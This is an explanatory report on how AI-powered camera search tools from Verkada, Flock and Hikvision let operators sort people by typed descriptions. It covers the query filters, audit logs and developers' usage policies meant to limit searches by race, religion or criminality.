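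A more capable model won't necessarily detect the problem by itself either. Azizi and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence could serve as a warning. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1.0 when confidence separates good requests from bad ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. They tested CLIPSeg, an older model that marks the regions of a picture that match a phrase. Its confidence scored 0.88 at separating requests for people who were in the picture from requests for objects that weren't, such as a pizza. It scored 0.48 at separating requests for "the police officer", whose uniform was visible, from requests based on traits, like "the criminal". Confidence can reveal that a pizza is missing because nothing in the picture resembles one, but some person will always resemble what the model associates with "criminal".

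SAM 3, which separately checks whether a phrase applies, did better at 0.85, but it also rejected 43% of requests for occupations that were plainly visible. It had apparently become more likely to reject job titles in general, without learning which traits a picture can show.

Azizi and colleagues treat apparent race and sex as visible, and religion, nationality and criminality as not visible. Other categories are harder to place. Whether "police officer" is visible depends on the picture, since a uniform is good evidence but a face alone is not. Some researchers have also claimed that faces carry statistical traces of sexual orientation or political views. Critics, as Datta and colleagues recount, reply that the classifiers pick up how people choose to present themselves, which varies between cultures. Even if such a correlation is real, it is a weak basis for judging one person.

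The wording of a request can determine whether a model can answer it from what an image shows. A shop's camera can show someone putting a bottle into a coat pocket, and a good model can learn to detect that action equally well for every customer. Whether the customer is a thief depends on what happens at the till, and perhaps on what they meant to do.

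## Documented uses: what operators have asked for

Most phrases in the public record of camera searches describe something a camera can see, such as a hat, a tattoo or a backpack. Some also name a race, and a few refer to political or religious symbols. But the record has large gaps. Vendors choose the example queries they publish, and journalists who have analyzed some of the software can show only what an operator could do with it. Only search logs record what people typed, and the best public ones come from US police forces, because public-records laws let outsiders request them. Those laws generally don't cover private companies, so the lack of evidence about shops and office blocks doesn't mean they use the software more responsibly.

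### Verkada: from a passer-by to a search result

The US camera company Verkada used to let customers search for people only by attributes on a fixed list, such as clothing colour. In 2024 it added free-text search and announced that customers were "no longer restricted to a predefined list". Verkada's white paper (2024) describes how the feature works in unusual detail.

The camera itself detects people and vehicles, checking ten frames a second. It links its sightings of one person into a track. The software picks the most informative close-up from that track, ideally a sharp one with a visible face, and crops it to show only that person. The crop goes to Amazon's servers, where OpenCLIP encodes it. Cropping saves computing time and makes results more relevant, but it removes most of the scene that might explain what the person was doing.

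Verkada stores the model's output for the most recent 10,000 crops so that it can answer searches quickly. The software therefore converts these images of people into vectors before a user types in a category to compare them with.

The software processes the operator's query before passing it to the model. A filter rejects some queries, including ones about race or religion. The software may then change "person holding ski gear" to "a photo with person holding ski gear", because the model learned from captions that contain such phrases. It also interprets any time or place in the query, so the operator can limit the search to certain hours or cameras.

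Verkada's software then sets a range for each query, based on how that query's scores are distributed, and shows only the images whose scores fall inside it. This makes sense, since a similarity of 0.25 may be high for one phrase and ordinary for another, but it may also produce matches for a phrase that fits nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best matches score 0.32 for "person in a yellow vest" and 0.22 for "troublemaker". A fixed cut-off of 0.25 would return nobody for "troublemaker", but a cut-off that moves down with the scores could return the highest-scoring images even if all of them match poorly. The white paper doesn't give the formula, so the possibility that this happens in Verkada's product is only an inference, and the filter might reject the word first.

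Verkada also chose which kind of mistake to make more often. Engineers describe the trade-off with two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of correct matches the search returns, *FP* is the number of false matches it returns, and *FN* is the number of correct matches it misses. Suppose ten people in orange hats walk past a camera. A loose search that returns 30 pictures, nine of them right, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%. A stricter search that returns seven pictures, six of them right, has a recall of 60% and a precision of 86%.

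Verkada chose higher recall, reasoning that missing someone could harm an investigation more than a false match would. It gives no figures for either kind of error. It says customers will see some false matches and can filter them out themselves.

Verkada leaves the final decision to the operator, which is reasonable for orange hats because the operator can look through the 30 pictures and discard 21 of them. It doesn't work for an unsupported category such as "shoplifter", where the operator would have no better evidence than the model had, only a personal opinion of who looks like a shoplifter.

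Verkada suggests that hospitals search for "person washing hands" and factories for "person wearing safety vest". For shops, it recommends "person holding Louis Vuitton bag" as a way to identify shoplifting suspects. Holding a bag isn't evidence of theft. The model only finds people holding the bag, so whoever runs the search has to decide whether to suspect them.

These examples show what Verkada recommends. It is much harder for outsiders to find out what its customers type, because they have no equivalent of the audit log that each customer's administrators can use to review queries.

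### What people typed into Flock's search box

Police use is better documented, mainly because of logs from one vendor, Flock Safety, an Atlanta company best known for cameras that read licence plates. It has about 120,000 cameras across the US, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Its FreeForm feature lets police type a description instead of a plate number. Searches for people work only on full video cameras, not on the plate readers.

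Flock Safety offers "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example search on its product page, *Flock FreeForm*. The company says authorised users can also search cameras that other police forces, campuses, businesses and neighbouring properties share with them, and that the feature works without facial recognition. The page does not name the model, but it is fairly safe to infer that FreeForm compares phrases with images much as CLIP does.

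In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police departments had used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for people. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes more queries from the same data.

Police officers may not have typed all of 404 Media's examples. Cris van Pelt runs Have I Been Flocked?, a campaigning website that collects Flock's logs through public-records requests. In *The Platform* in March 2026, van Pelt attributed several FreeForm searches to a Flock sales executive who had an account with the police department in Dunwoody, Georgia. Other departments' logs recorded the executive's searches as Dunwoody's. Two of the phrases match 404 Media's examples word for word, and 404 Media illustrated its article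 with screenshots from van Pelt's site. Coincidence is unlikely because one of the matching phrases is as specific as "person wearing orange vest and construction hat".

Other Flock accounts also appear in the logs. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* counts 606 searches of Dunwoody's cameras by an account named "Flock Intelligence" between August and December 2025, more than 80% of them through FreeForm. The account may simply have been used to test or demonstrate a natural-language tool of the same name, which Flock announced in August 2025, the month the account first appears, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). The logs don't show who was using the account, though, and the website treats it as a mystery and considers harmless testing unlikely. Another Flock-owned account, "Flock City PD", searched real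 cameras for religious and political symbols, apparently to demonstrate what police should not look for, according to 404 Media's *Flock* coverage.

| Phrase typed | Who typed it, on the evidence so far |
|---|---|
| "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" | Police, according to 404 Media |
| "male with tattoos" | Police, according to Jalopnik |
| "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair, black shorts with blue and white shoes" | Police, according to Jalopnik |
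| "person on skateboard" | Police, according to 404 Media; a Flock sales executive, according to van Pelt |
| "person wearing orange vest and construction hat" | Police, according to 404 Media; a Flock sales executive, according to van Pelt |
| "yellow backpack" | The Flock Intelligence account |
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | The Flock Intelligence account |
| "Star of David" | The Flock City PD account |

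The search for the woman in the grey shirt reads like a witness's description of one person, with race as one detail among several. Police circulated such descriptions long before they had AI. A search for "white woman" alone would instead sort everyone on the street by race and sex.

An open-vocabulary model blurs that distinction. If FreeForm works like CLIP, it turns the whole description into a single vector, and an officer can't see how much of a match came from the shoes and how much from the race. A woman who matches the described race but not the shoes could rank above a woman of another race wearing exactly the clothes the witness described.

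404 Media reports that police may have typed political phrases too, but several of the clearest examples came from Flock's own accounts. Many of these searches were for vehicles. The model may well find bumper stickers reliably, because they are visible, but here a sticker serves as a proxy for the driver's beliefs, which the camera can't see. It is an unreliable proxy, since the driver may have borrowed the car or bought it with the sticker already on.

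### A description left running

Flock's software can run ongoing searches as well as one-time ones. In September 2026, WIRED reporters reconstructed part of its interface from the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. According to TechRadar, they found an "AI-powered watch list". An officer selects part of a city, and the software monitors the video cameras there until someone fits a written description, such as "person wearing scrubs".

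The code shows that Flock built the feature, and Flock's product page advertises alerts for when "your suspect appears". Neither is evidence that an officer has left a particular description running, or of what that description was.

In the scrubs example, even software that never made a mistake would report every nurse who walked to work through the marked area. When police search old footage, they usually start from an incident, and the time and place connect the people in the footage to it. But a person who triggers a watch-list alert may have no connection to the incident beyond matching a few words.

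Before using Flock's software, officers must accept a notice that begins "You are responsible for your searches". Flock also warns them that its AI can make mistakes. The notice makes officers responsible for acting on matches but gives no error rate, and TechRadar points out that they have no real way to judge how inaccurate a result might be.

### Ethnic labels that the software never matched

The largest documented set of ethnic searches appears in Flock's audit logs, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, obtained and checked for references to Romani people. EFF found that more than 80 law enforcement agencies had run hundreds of searches with "roma" or an ethnic slur between June 2024 and October 2025. These searches did not involve matching words to images.

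Officers had entered words such as "roma" in the field where Flock asks for the reason for a search. Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* lists "Reason" and "Text Prompt" as separate log columns, and the text prompt holds the FreeForm description. So the software did not compare the word "roma" with pictures of drivers. When the sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, gave a slur followed by "scam" as its reason, the system searched 14,467 cameras for a dark pick-up truck.

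Police in Palos Heights, Illinois, told EFF that their searches belonged to one fraud investigation and conceded that the language was inappropriate. Police in Irvine, California, who were investigating organised thefts, suggested that their officers could use a case number or a different term. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, who had run more than 150 such searches, defended them, saying that detectives have to use the exact terms attached to a case, including terms from other agencies' files.

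EFF calls the searches racist by definition. Some of the explanations are plausible for individual entries, and EFF dropped one agency from its list after learning that the word was somebody's name. But in many entries the officer mentioned no crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, gave the slur as their reason six times while using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. Those searches are harder to explain as the name of a case, and EFF reads them as targeting a whole travelling community.

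In these searches, the ethnic category was in the officer's reasoning and never reached an image model, so a fairer model or training data without the word "roma" would have made no difference. The searches passed through the systems of thousands of other agencies, and EFF found no sign that any of them had objected. Outsiders found out because the log preserved the officers' words.

The reason field is a poor guide to what officers are doing, though. EFF also found entries such as "LMAO" and "asdfg", according to 404 Media. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reports that police used "loitering" labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot, but it is unclear whether officers typed the word as something for the software to find or as their reason for searching.

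A single picture can't show how long someone has been standing in a place. Verkada offers loitering alerts that track people's movements over time, separately from its text search. A CLIP-like model given the word "loitering" could only look for people who resemble those in pictures with that caption.

### Hikvision's label and its search box

Hikvision has sold cameras with both a fixed ethnic label and a free-text search. The trade publication IPVM (2019) found a page on the company's Chinese website for a camera that could reportedly detect a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han". The Han are China's majority ethnic group, and the Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has interned in large numbers. Hikvision claimed an accuracy of at least 90%. The page had been up for about seven months, and Hikvision deleted it soon after IPVM asked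 about it.

The deleted page is good evidence that Hikvision marketed the function, but it doesn't show where anyone installed such a camera or whether it worked as advertised.

Even the advertised accuracy would produce mostly false matches in many places. Suppose that one passer-by in 100 is Uyghur and that the camera is right 90% of the time about both Uyghurs and everyone else. Of 10,000 passers-by, it would flag 90 of the 100 Uyghurs and 990 of the other 9,900 people. Only about 8% of the people it flagged would be Uyghur:

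$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083$$

Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that a firmware update had removed it. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* objects that Hikvision offered no proof and that its product page had named Uyghurs. It adds that China's Ministry of Public Security includes Uyghur recognition in its guidelines and that many police tenders require it, so the company had a strong incentive to keep the function. Hikvision's statement might also refer to an older product, which only marked people as "ethnic minority" or not.

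In June 2025 Hikvision launched AcuSeek NVR, a video recorder with a search box. In its press release (Hikvision, 2025), the company suggests phrases like "person on a phone call" and "child carrying a backpack", and promises that users need no professional training. Customers can also save their own search phrases. None of the examples mentions ethnicity, and it is unknown whether AcuSeek would accept the word "Uyghur" or associate it with particular faces.

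In 2019 IPVM learned from a web page that a Hikvision camera sorted people by ethnicity, because Hikvision had listed the category in the specification. When customers type their own categories, there may be no such document, and an outsider would need the customer's search log or access to the product. IPVM reports that Hikvision has long called itself only a "product supplier" that can't control how customers use its cameras. The built-in Uyghur label undermined that defence. The defence sounds more plausible for a product with a search box, although a customer who typed the label might get the same result.

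### Sorting people by written records

The clearest recent case that goes beyond pictures is OS Investigate, another Flock product. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* describes the tool, which WIRED reconstructed in August 2026 from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The tool can connect vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases. Officers start from ready-made written prompts, which they can edit.

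One prompt is a request to map the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them. Another is a request to flag vehicles that have visited three or more shops in three days. For 14 of the prompts WIRED examined, the officer enters only a location, a time span and a pattern of behaviour, without a plate, name or physical description, and gets back a list of matching people or vehicles. The tool can also link a licence plate to names, relatives and phone numbers.

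Most of these criteria are matters of record. Anyone with the file can check whether someone has been arrested more than twice. The inference comes afterwards, when an officer treats the people on the list as suspects. That inference can be wrong, since a delivery driver will visit three shops in three days as part of the job, and repeated arrests are not convictions.

The vendor and the operator also share authorship of these prompts. Flock wrote them, and an officer may change them or use them as they are. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told WIRED that the wording affects the result. He argued that asking the system whether there are criminal patterns will produce something different from telling it to find them.

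Flock did not dispute the features that WIRED described. It said it was still developing the tool with a small group of police partners and might change it before a wider release. WIRED did not see the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. The files therefore document what Flock designed, and include no case in which the tool led police to a particular person.

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts and find students who appeared to support Hamas. That category is contestable, since software could easily confuse support for Hamas with support for Palestinians. The report's description would also fit a keyword search or a purpose-built classifier, so it doesn't verify that an official typed a category into a language model.

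### No documented search for "criminal"

No known deployment has used "criminal" as a label on an open-vocabulary model. The evidence about that word comes from researchers' tests, and police and shops may never have typed it into a camera search.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can see so little. Van Pelt reports that in December 2025 Flock told customers it was removing officers' names, licence plates and free-text reasons from its audit logs. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* also reports that Flock severely limited the information in the logs. A law enforcement bulletin from the same month advised officers to keep the reason for a query "as vague as permissible", according to van Pelt. An audit like EFF's would now be much harder to repeat.

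Operators may also have little reason to type the word "suspect". An officer has usually decided whom to look for before searching, and can get better results by typing what the person was wearing. Flock advertises an alert for "your suspect", but the software searches for something like a blue shirt and a cowboy hat.

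## The filters vendors place between operator and model

A contrastive model accepts any category, so a vendor that wants to block some searches has to add a query filter. The filter checks the operator's phrase before any results appear, usually in two stages.

The first stage compares the phrase with a list of banned words or sequences of characters. This is fast and predictable, but it matches only spelling, not meaning. If "monkey" is banned because people use it as a racist insult, a guard searching for a child with a toy monkey will also get no results.

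The second stage is a moderation model, a separate AI that scores the whole phrase on how likely it is to be hateful, sexual or otherwise objectionable. It may catch an insult that contains no banned word. The vendor chooses the cut-off score, and a stricter cut-off blocks more objectionable searches but also more harmless ones.

The vendor also decides what happens to a phrase that fails the filter. The software can block the search, warn the operator but let the search go ahead, or only log it. If the software blocks the search, the vendor has made the decision. If it warns the operator, the operator decides. If it only logs the search, the decision is left to whoever reads the log later, which may be no one.

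### Verkada's list

Verkada's *AI-Powered Search Moderation Policy and FAQ* names eight kinds of search that the company prohibits:

- the race, ethnicity or nationality of a person
- a person's educational qualifications or religious beliefs
- subjective descriptions, such as "attractive" or "wealthy"
- content that someone would have to infer from the image, such as "coolest person in the world"
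- sexual content or innuendo
- names of specific people
- offensive descriptions of people or objects, such as "dumb person"
- slurs that equate people with animals

Verkada drew its banned strings from open-source data, and the policy links to a public collection called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The strings cover all six languages that the search accepts. If a query contains one of them, the software rejects the search and hides any results. Verkada also checks queries with OpenAI's moderation service, which returns a yes-or-no flag for a piece of text, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. OpenAI's judgement of what counts as harmful therefore helps determine what a shop's security guard can search for, even though OpenAI neither sells the cameras nor trained the model that searches them.

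Neither of these borrowed tools helps much with the first item on Verkada's list. "Asian woman" is neither obscene nor hateful, so a tool built to find abuse isn't designed to flag it. A vendor that wants to stop customers from sorting people by race has to add its own rule, as Verkada says it did.

The list includes some categories because sorting people by them is wrong or risky even when the model gets it right, and others because no picture could show who belongs in them. It omits sex, age, disability and political opinion. It also omits "criminal", although the ban on inferred content ought to cover both that word and "shoplifter". Yet in the same document Verkada gives "retailers looking to identify shoplifters" as a reason for building the feature.

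Verkada's engineers test the filter by sorting thousands of their own queries into "appropriate" and "inappropriate" and adjusting the rules to match. They can change the blocklist within minutes. The company does not use customers' queries to improve its products without consent, except for feedback that customers choose to send. This protects customers' privacy but leaves the engineers mostly guessing what people will type.

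Verkada says it avoided making the filter so strict that the search became less useful. It also warns that results may be inaccurate or offensive because the underlying model learned from public internet data. It doesn't say how many prohibited queries get through or how many harmless ones the filter blocks, so customers can't tell how strict the filter is in practice.

### Flock's rules and the "Star of David" test

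Flock described its filter in April 2026, after people in Dunwoody, Georgia, had questioned what its staff were doing on the city's cameras. *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026), a post on the company's blog, gives three rules for FreeForm searches. Searches containing certain slurs or sexual innuendo return nothing, and neither do searches for a person's name or other personal information. If a search might affect rights under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech, religion and assembly, the officer sees a warning that proceeding will send the search to a superior for review.

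A few lines later, Thomas describes the third rule differently. He gives "Cross bumper sticker", "Star of David" and "Japanese flag" as examples of phrases the filter has to "recognize, flag, and block", and writes that such searches "should not return results". If a search returns nothing, a superior has little to review. Flock may block some symbols and only warn about others, but Thomas doesn't say so.

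His evidence that the filter works is a demonstration in Dunwoody, where a Flock employee searched for "Star of David", which the filter blocked, and "Cowboy hat", which it allowed. *Flock City PD* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Flock's demonstration account also searched for "coexist bumper sticker" and "white truck with a trump sticker".

Thomas compares this to cybersecurity, where testers simulate an attack to prove that a defence holds. It is a fair comparison, but one blocked phrase proves very little. If a filter misses a share *m* of the phrases it should stop, the chance that it will stop *n* randomly chosen ones in a row is

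$$(1 - m)^n$$

A filter that misses 90% of prohibited phrases would pass a one-phrase test one time in ten. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, a tester would need to try about 300 phrases without a failure, and those phrases would have to resemble what officers type.

Thomas also argues that Flock has to run these tests in real-world conditions. His example is the Tesla Cybertruck, which looked like nothing Flock's software had processed before. Real-world testing makes sense for a model that recognises cars, but Flock could use staged footage to test a filter that checks only the typed phrase. It would learn just as much, without the risk that a failed test returns images of real people.

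One of the Dunwoody demonstrations involved a camera at a Jewish community centre. Thomas says staff viewed it once, with the city's permission, and that Flock will train employees to hold demonstrations only in more public places, such as retail car parks. People in those places will still appear in the demonstrations.

### What the filter did in practice

Dunwoody's logs are a better test because they record how the filter responded to many phrases. Have I Been Flocked? lists the responses to the account named "Flock Intelligence" between August and December 2025. The table adds the "Star of David" result that Thomas reports.

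| Phrase | Filter's response |
|---|---|
| "yellow backpack" | Allowed |
| "vehicle with a Falcons logo" | Allowed |
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warning |
| "american flag" | Warning |
| "pink breast cancer awareness plate" | Warning |
| "german shepard in back of pickup truck" | Warning |
| "car with two occupants" | Blocked |
| "crazy looking car" | Blocked |
| "Star of David" | Blocked |

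The website counts a warning as a search that went ahead, and concludes that every political search got through. If so, the logs fit Thomas's first description of the third rule better than his second. Searches for national flags produced only a warning in 2025, although he lists the Japanese flag among the searches that should return nothing. Flock may have tightened the rule after those searches. The account belonged to Flock, not a police force, so its searches can't show whether police superiors review anything.

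Some of the other responses look like plain errors. The filter probably warned about the dog because "german" is a nationality. It blocked "crazy looking car", which insults nobody, but van Pelt reports that it approved "tweaker on a bike". "Tweaker" is slang for someone who uses methamphetamine, so it is both an insult and a category a camera can't verify. Thomas's rules cover only "specific" slurs, so the word may not have been on the list.

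### Race words and proxies

It is harder to tell whether Flock's filter stops searches by race. Van Pelt writes that Flock opened FreeForm to early users in March 2025, and the Dunwoody logs show a filter running by that August. But Thomas's rules of April 2026 mention only racial slurs, not ordinary racial descriptions. In July 2026 Jalopnik reported Flock's denial that anyone could search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, and in September TechRadar reported blocks on terms related to race, ethnicity and religion.

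The clearest counterexample is the search for a "white woman" in a grey shirt and black shorts. Jalopnik gives no date for it, so either Flock added the block too late to stop the search or the block failed to catch a plain racial description.

The filter might fail because "white" and "black" are names of races and also two of the most common words in descriptions of clothes. A vendor can't ban the words without blocking searches for a black backpack. A moderation model can use the context to tell "white woman" from "white shirt". But even if it does this perfectly, the image model compresses the whole description into one vector and may not keep "white" attached to the shirt. An operator who asks only about clothes could therefore get results that lean towards one race.

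Searches for garments raise a different problem, because they can sort people by religion without using any forbidden word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 passers-by belong to a religious minority, and that 200 of them wear a particular garment, as do 50 of the other 9,500. An accurate search for the garment returns 250 people, of whom 80% belong to the minority. It misses the 300 members who don't wear the garment, but it still sorts people by religion far better than chance. The garment is a proxy for the religion because of how people dress, and a filter can't detect that from the words alone.

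The vendor could ban the garment too, but then police couldn't search for a missing person who was wearing it. It could instead check whether a search returns mostly people from one group. To do that, its software would have to sort everyone in the results by religion or race, which the filter is meant to prevent.

A query filter can stop an operator from naming a category. This removes the most direct way to sort people by it and signals to a careless operator that the vendor regards the search as improper. But the results may still sort people by that category.

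### The vendor's share in the choice

Officers accept responsibility for their searches on an agreement screen, where they also promise not to use the tool in "illegal, harmful, or abusive ways", according to TechRadar. The publication also reports that Flock records all queries for security and auditing.

But the officer can choose only from the phrases that Flock's filter lets through. The filter warns about a Trump sticker and allows a Falcons logo. Verkada barred customers from searching by education and left sex off its list. In both cases, the vendor decides which categories the software will apply to people before the operator types anything. The ImageNet team did much the same when it removed nouns from its list of kinds of person.

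ImageNet's list was finite, though, so the team could eliminate a category by removing its noun. A list of banned searches still permits every category that nobody at the vendor thought to ban. When Verkada replaced its older fixed menu, which allowed only the categories it had chosen, with a search box and a blocklist, it stopped approving categories one by one but could still ban some.

However strong Hikvision's "product supplier" defence is, a vendor that can change its blocklist in minutes still has some control after the sale over what its customers search for, at least while the filter runs on the vendor's own systems. An agreement screen doesn't remove that control, though how much blame should follow from it is a separate question.

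### Search reasons and audit logs

Flock has a second filter, which checks the reason an officer gives for a search. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) explains that if the reason relates to immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the software leaves out the cameras of any agency that has switched the filter on. In states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches, Flock switches it on automatically.

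The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that this kind of control has already failed. Its *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* describes a tool that Flock introduced in June 2025 to stop searches for impermissible purposes, such as abortion cases in states that protect the data. Officers found that the software accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, which the ACLU dismisses as a list of acceptable answers that officers can pick from, true or not. The ACLU of Maine's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as It Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* adds that one Oregon police department entered only "investigation" as the reason for 111 searches in September 2025.

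A filter on the reasons operators give for a search is weaker than a filter on the descriptions they type. An operator who has to rephrase a description may get worse results, because the wording changes what the model finds. The reason doesn't affect which pictures the model returns, so an operator can enter a vague or false one and get the same results.

Logs are supposed to reveal inappropriate searches that the filters don't stop. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search* says a customer's administrators can review past queries to check that nobody has attempted an inappropriate one. That check works only if the log includes failed attempts. Thomas writes that Flock permanently logs every search, and the Dunwoody logs do include blocked FreeForm phrases. But in describing its filter on the reasons officers enter for searches, Flock says the platform doesn't "process, store, or log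 any prohibited queries". If so, a supervisor can't see that an officer tried a forbidden reason several times before finding one that worked.

Someone also has to read the log and object to what is in it, and EFF found no sign that anyone did so for the searches with ethnic slurs. The logs have given readers less information since December 2025, when Flock removed some of the fields. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* lists the search filters among the missing fields.

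### The controls due by January 2027

In August 2026 Flock announced that several optional controls would become mandatory for police customers by January 1. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, describe the main ones. An audit tool will look for abnormal search behaviour and lock the officer out until the department reviews it. Officers will have to enter a code from their records system that ties each search to a case, and the software will flag emergency overrides for review. Each customer will be able to choose the types of offence for which outside agencies may search its cameras. Flock is also cutting its standard data retention period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence.

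Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that civil liberties advocates had long asked for the case codes, and that the limits on outside searches let cities use the system in line with "community values". Some evidence supports the audit tool too. That same week, police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of misusing the system, including four officers, and said they had learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit function. Patrick Krieg, a police major in Dunwoody, praises Flock in Police Magazine as the only vendor whose software has ever alerted his department to any type of bias.

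The ACLU replies that nobody outside Flock has evaluated the tool. Dozens of officers have faced arrest, dismissal or other discipline for misusing Flock, but without knowing how many misused it, outsiders can't tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. This objection seems right, and the Savannah case doesn't resolve it, because catching one case doesn't show how many others the tool missed. The ACLU is less critical of the shorter storage period, which it calls a possible step in the right direction. However, it recommends 48 hours and worries that the exception for evidence could preserve far more than evidence.

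Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the technology, objects that the controls still let police officers decide who gets searched for. He told Rankin and Lauer that judges should make that decision. Chuck Wexler, who runs a police research organisation, thinks a balance is possible but more likely to come from police departments' own policies than from changes by the company.

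Most of these controls suit the most publicised abuse, officers looking up partners and relatives. The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of unauthorised use, many of them for such searches. A case code makes these searches harder to disguise. But none of the announced controls checks the description an officer types, so a search for a genuine case can still sort people by ethnicity. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, were early testers of the audit tool, according to Police Magazine. The same force defended its ethnic search terms as coming from case files.

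## Developers' usage policies and how they are enforced

A vendor's query filter checks the words an operator types. Developers mostly rely on a less direct control, a usage policy that sets rules for what customers may do with the model. A policy can't stop a search by itself. Its effect depends on whether the developer can detect violations and what it can do about them.

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms that five developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), had published by November 2025, and found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were. A year later, the rules on sorting people differ in the same ways.

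### What the four policies forbid

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Customers may not evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data (body measurements such as the shape of a face). OpenAI gives social scoring, profiling and "inferring sensitive attributes" as examples. A separate rule bars customers from predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling".

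Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has narrower rules on categories and much broader ones on policing. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to November 12, 2026. Customers may not use Claude in a system that uses biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. They may not use it to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent", which could be read as allowing a company to score people if it tells them. They also may not use Claude for predictive policing, or to suggest whom to investigate, charge or arrest.

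Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bars customers from tracking or monitoring people without their consent and from using biometrics without legally required consent. It also requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment and housing. It has no clause on crime prediction, social scoring or biometric categories. Google's cloud policy bars customers of its mapping service from limiting access to "sensitive consumer opportunities" on the basis of demographics, but its rules for cloud services in general don't mention sorting people by trait.

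Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to a model that anyone can download after accepting the licence. It prohibits users from inferring "private or sensitive information", including demographic information, unless they have the legal right to do so. Whether a user may make such inferences under the policy therefore depends on the law where they are.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
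|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring protected attributes | Banned | Banned for listed traits if inferred from biometric data | No specific rule | Banned unless the user has the legal right |
| Predicting crime from traits | Banned if based solely on traits or profiling | Banned as predictive policing | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Social scoring | Banned | Banned without notification or consent | No specific rule | No specific rule |
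| Sorting people by biometric data | Banned | Banned for listed traits | Requires any consent the law demands | Covered only by the general rule on sensitive information |

The policies can treat the same request differently. Suppose an employer asks a generative model to read job applications and mark the candidates whose names suggest they are Muslim. OpenAI's ban on inferring sensitive attributes covers this directly, but Anthropic's rule on religious belief does not, because it applies only to biometric data and a name isn't biometric data. Anthropic would have to rely on its general ban on discriminatory practices, and whether that applies depends on what the employer does with the list. Anthropic lets customers screen and rank job candidates as long as a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the candidate is told that AI helped produce it.

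A shop that asks which customer on camera looks like a thief would also break OpenAI's rule against classifying people by their traits. Anthropic's list of biometric categories doesn't include criminality, but Anthropic could still object that the shop was tracking people without their consent, and so could Google.

The word "solely" makes OpenAI's rule on predicting crime open to dispute. Flock's OS Investigate tool combines arrest records with the movements of vehicles. A company selling a similar tool built on an OpenAI model could say that it relied on conduct as well as traits, and OpenAI would then have to argue that this is still profiling.

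Usage policies can restrict a police search even when the search phrase is harmless, because some rules depend on who is searching and why. OpenAI requires its approval for any law enforcement purpose, and Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent through previously collected data, including in police investigations. These rules can apply to an officer who searches stored footage for a "person in a red jacket", even though the phrase names no sensitive trait and should pass a vendor's filter, which checks the wording.

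Developers can also change their policies quickly, and it can be hard to tell what has changed. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, an item in a newsletter that tracks such policies, reported in 2026 that Meta had deleted six bans from the worldwide terms of its Meta AI assistant, including those on social scoring, predictive policing and biometric categories. In the next issue, *The Rest* reported that Meta had put six such bans into its worldwide acceptable use policy. Meta probably moved the bans, but the two reports don't establish this. The newsletter points out that a company whose own rules were based on the deleted clauses would have had to check where they had gone.

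Usage policies for new products can have gaps. Meta's September 2026 rules for apps on its camera glasses forbid developers to use the sensors to identify people by face or voice without Meta's approval (Meta, 2026). They also ban apps that analyse people nearby to help a user approach them against their wishes. The rules do not specifically forbid an app that labels passers-by with a race or religion without identifying them.

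### Exceptions for governments

Police forces and armies have the most power over the people they sort and are also the customers most likely to get exceptions to developers' usage policies.

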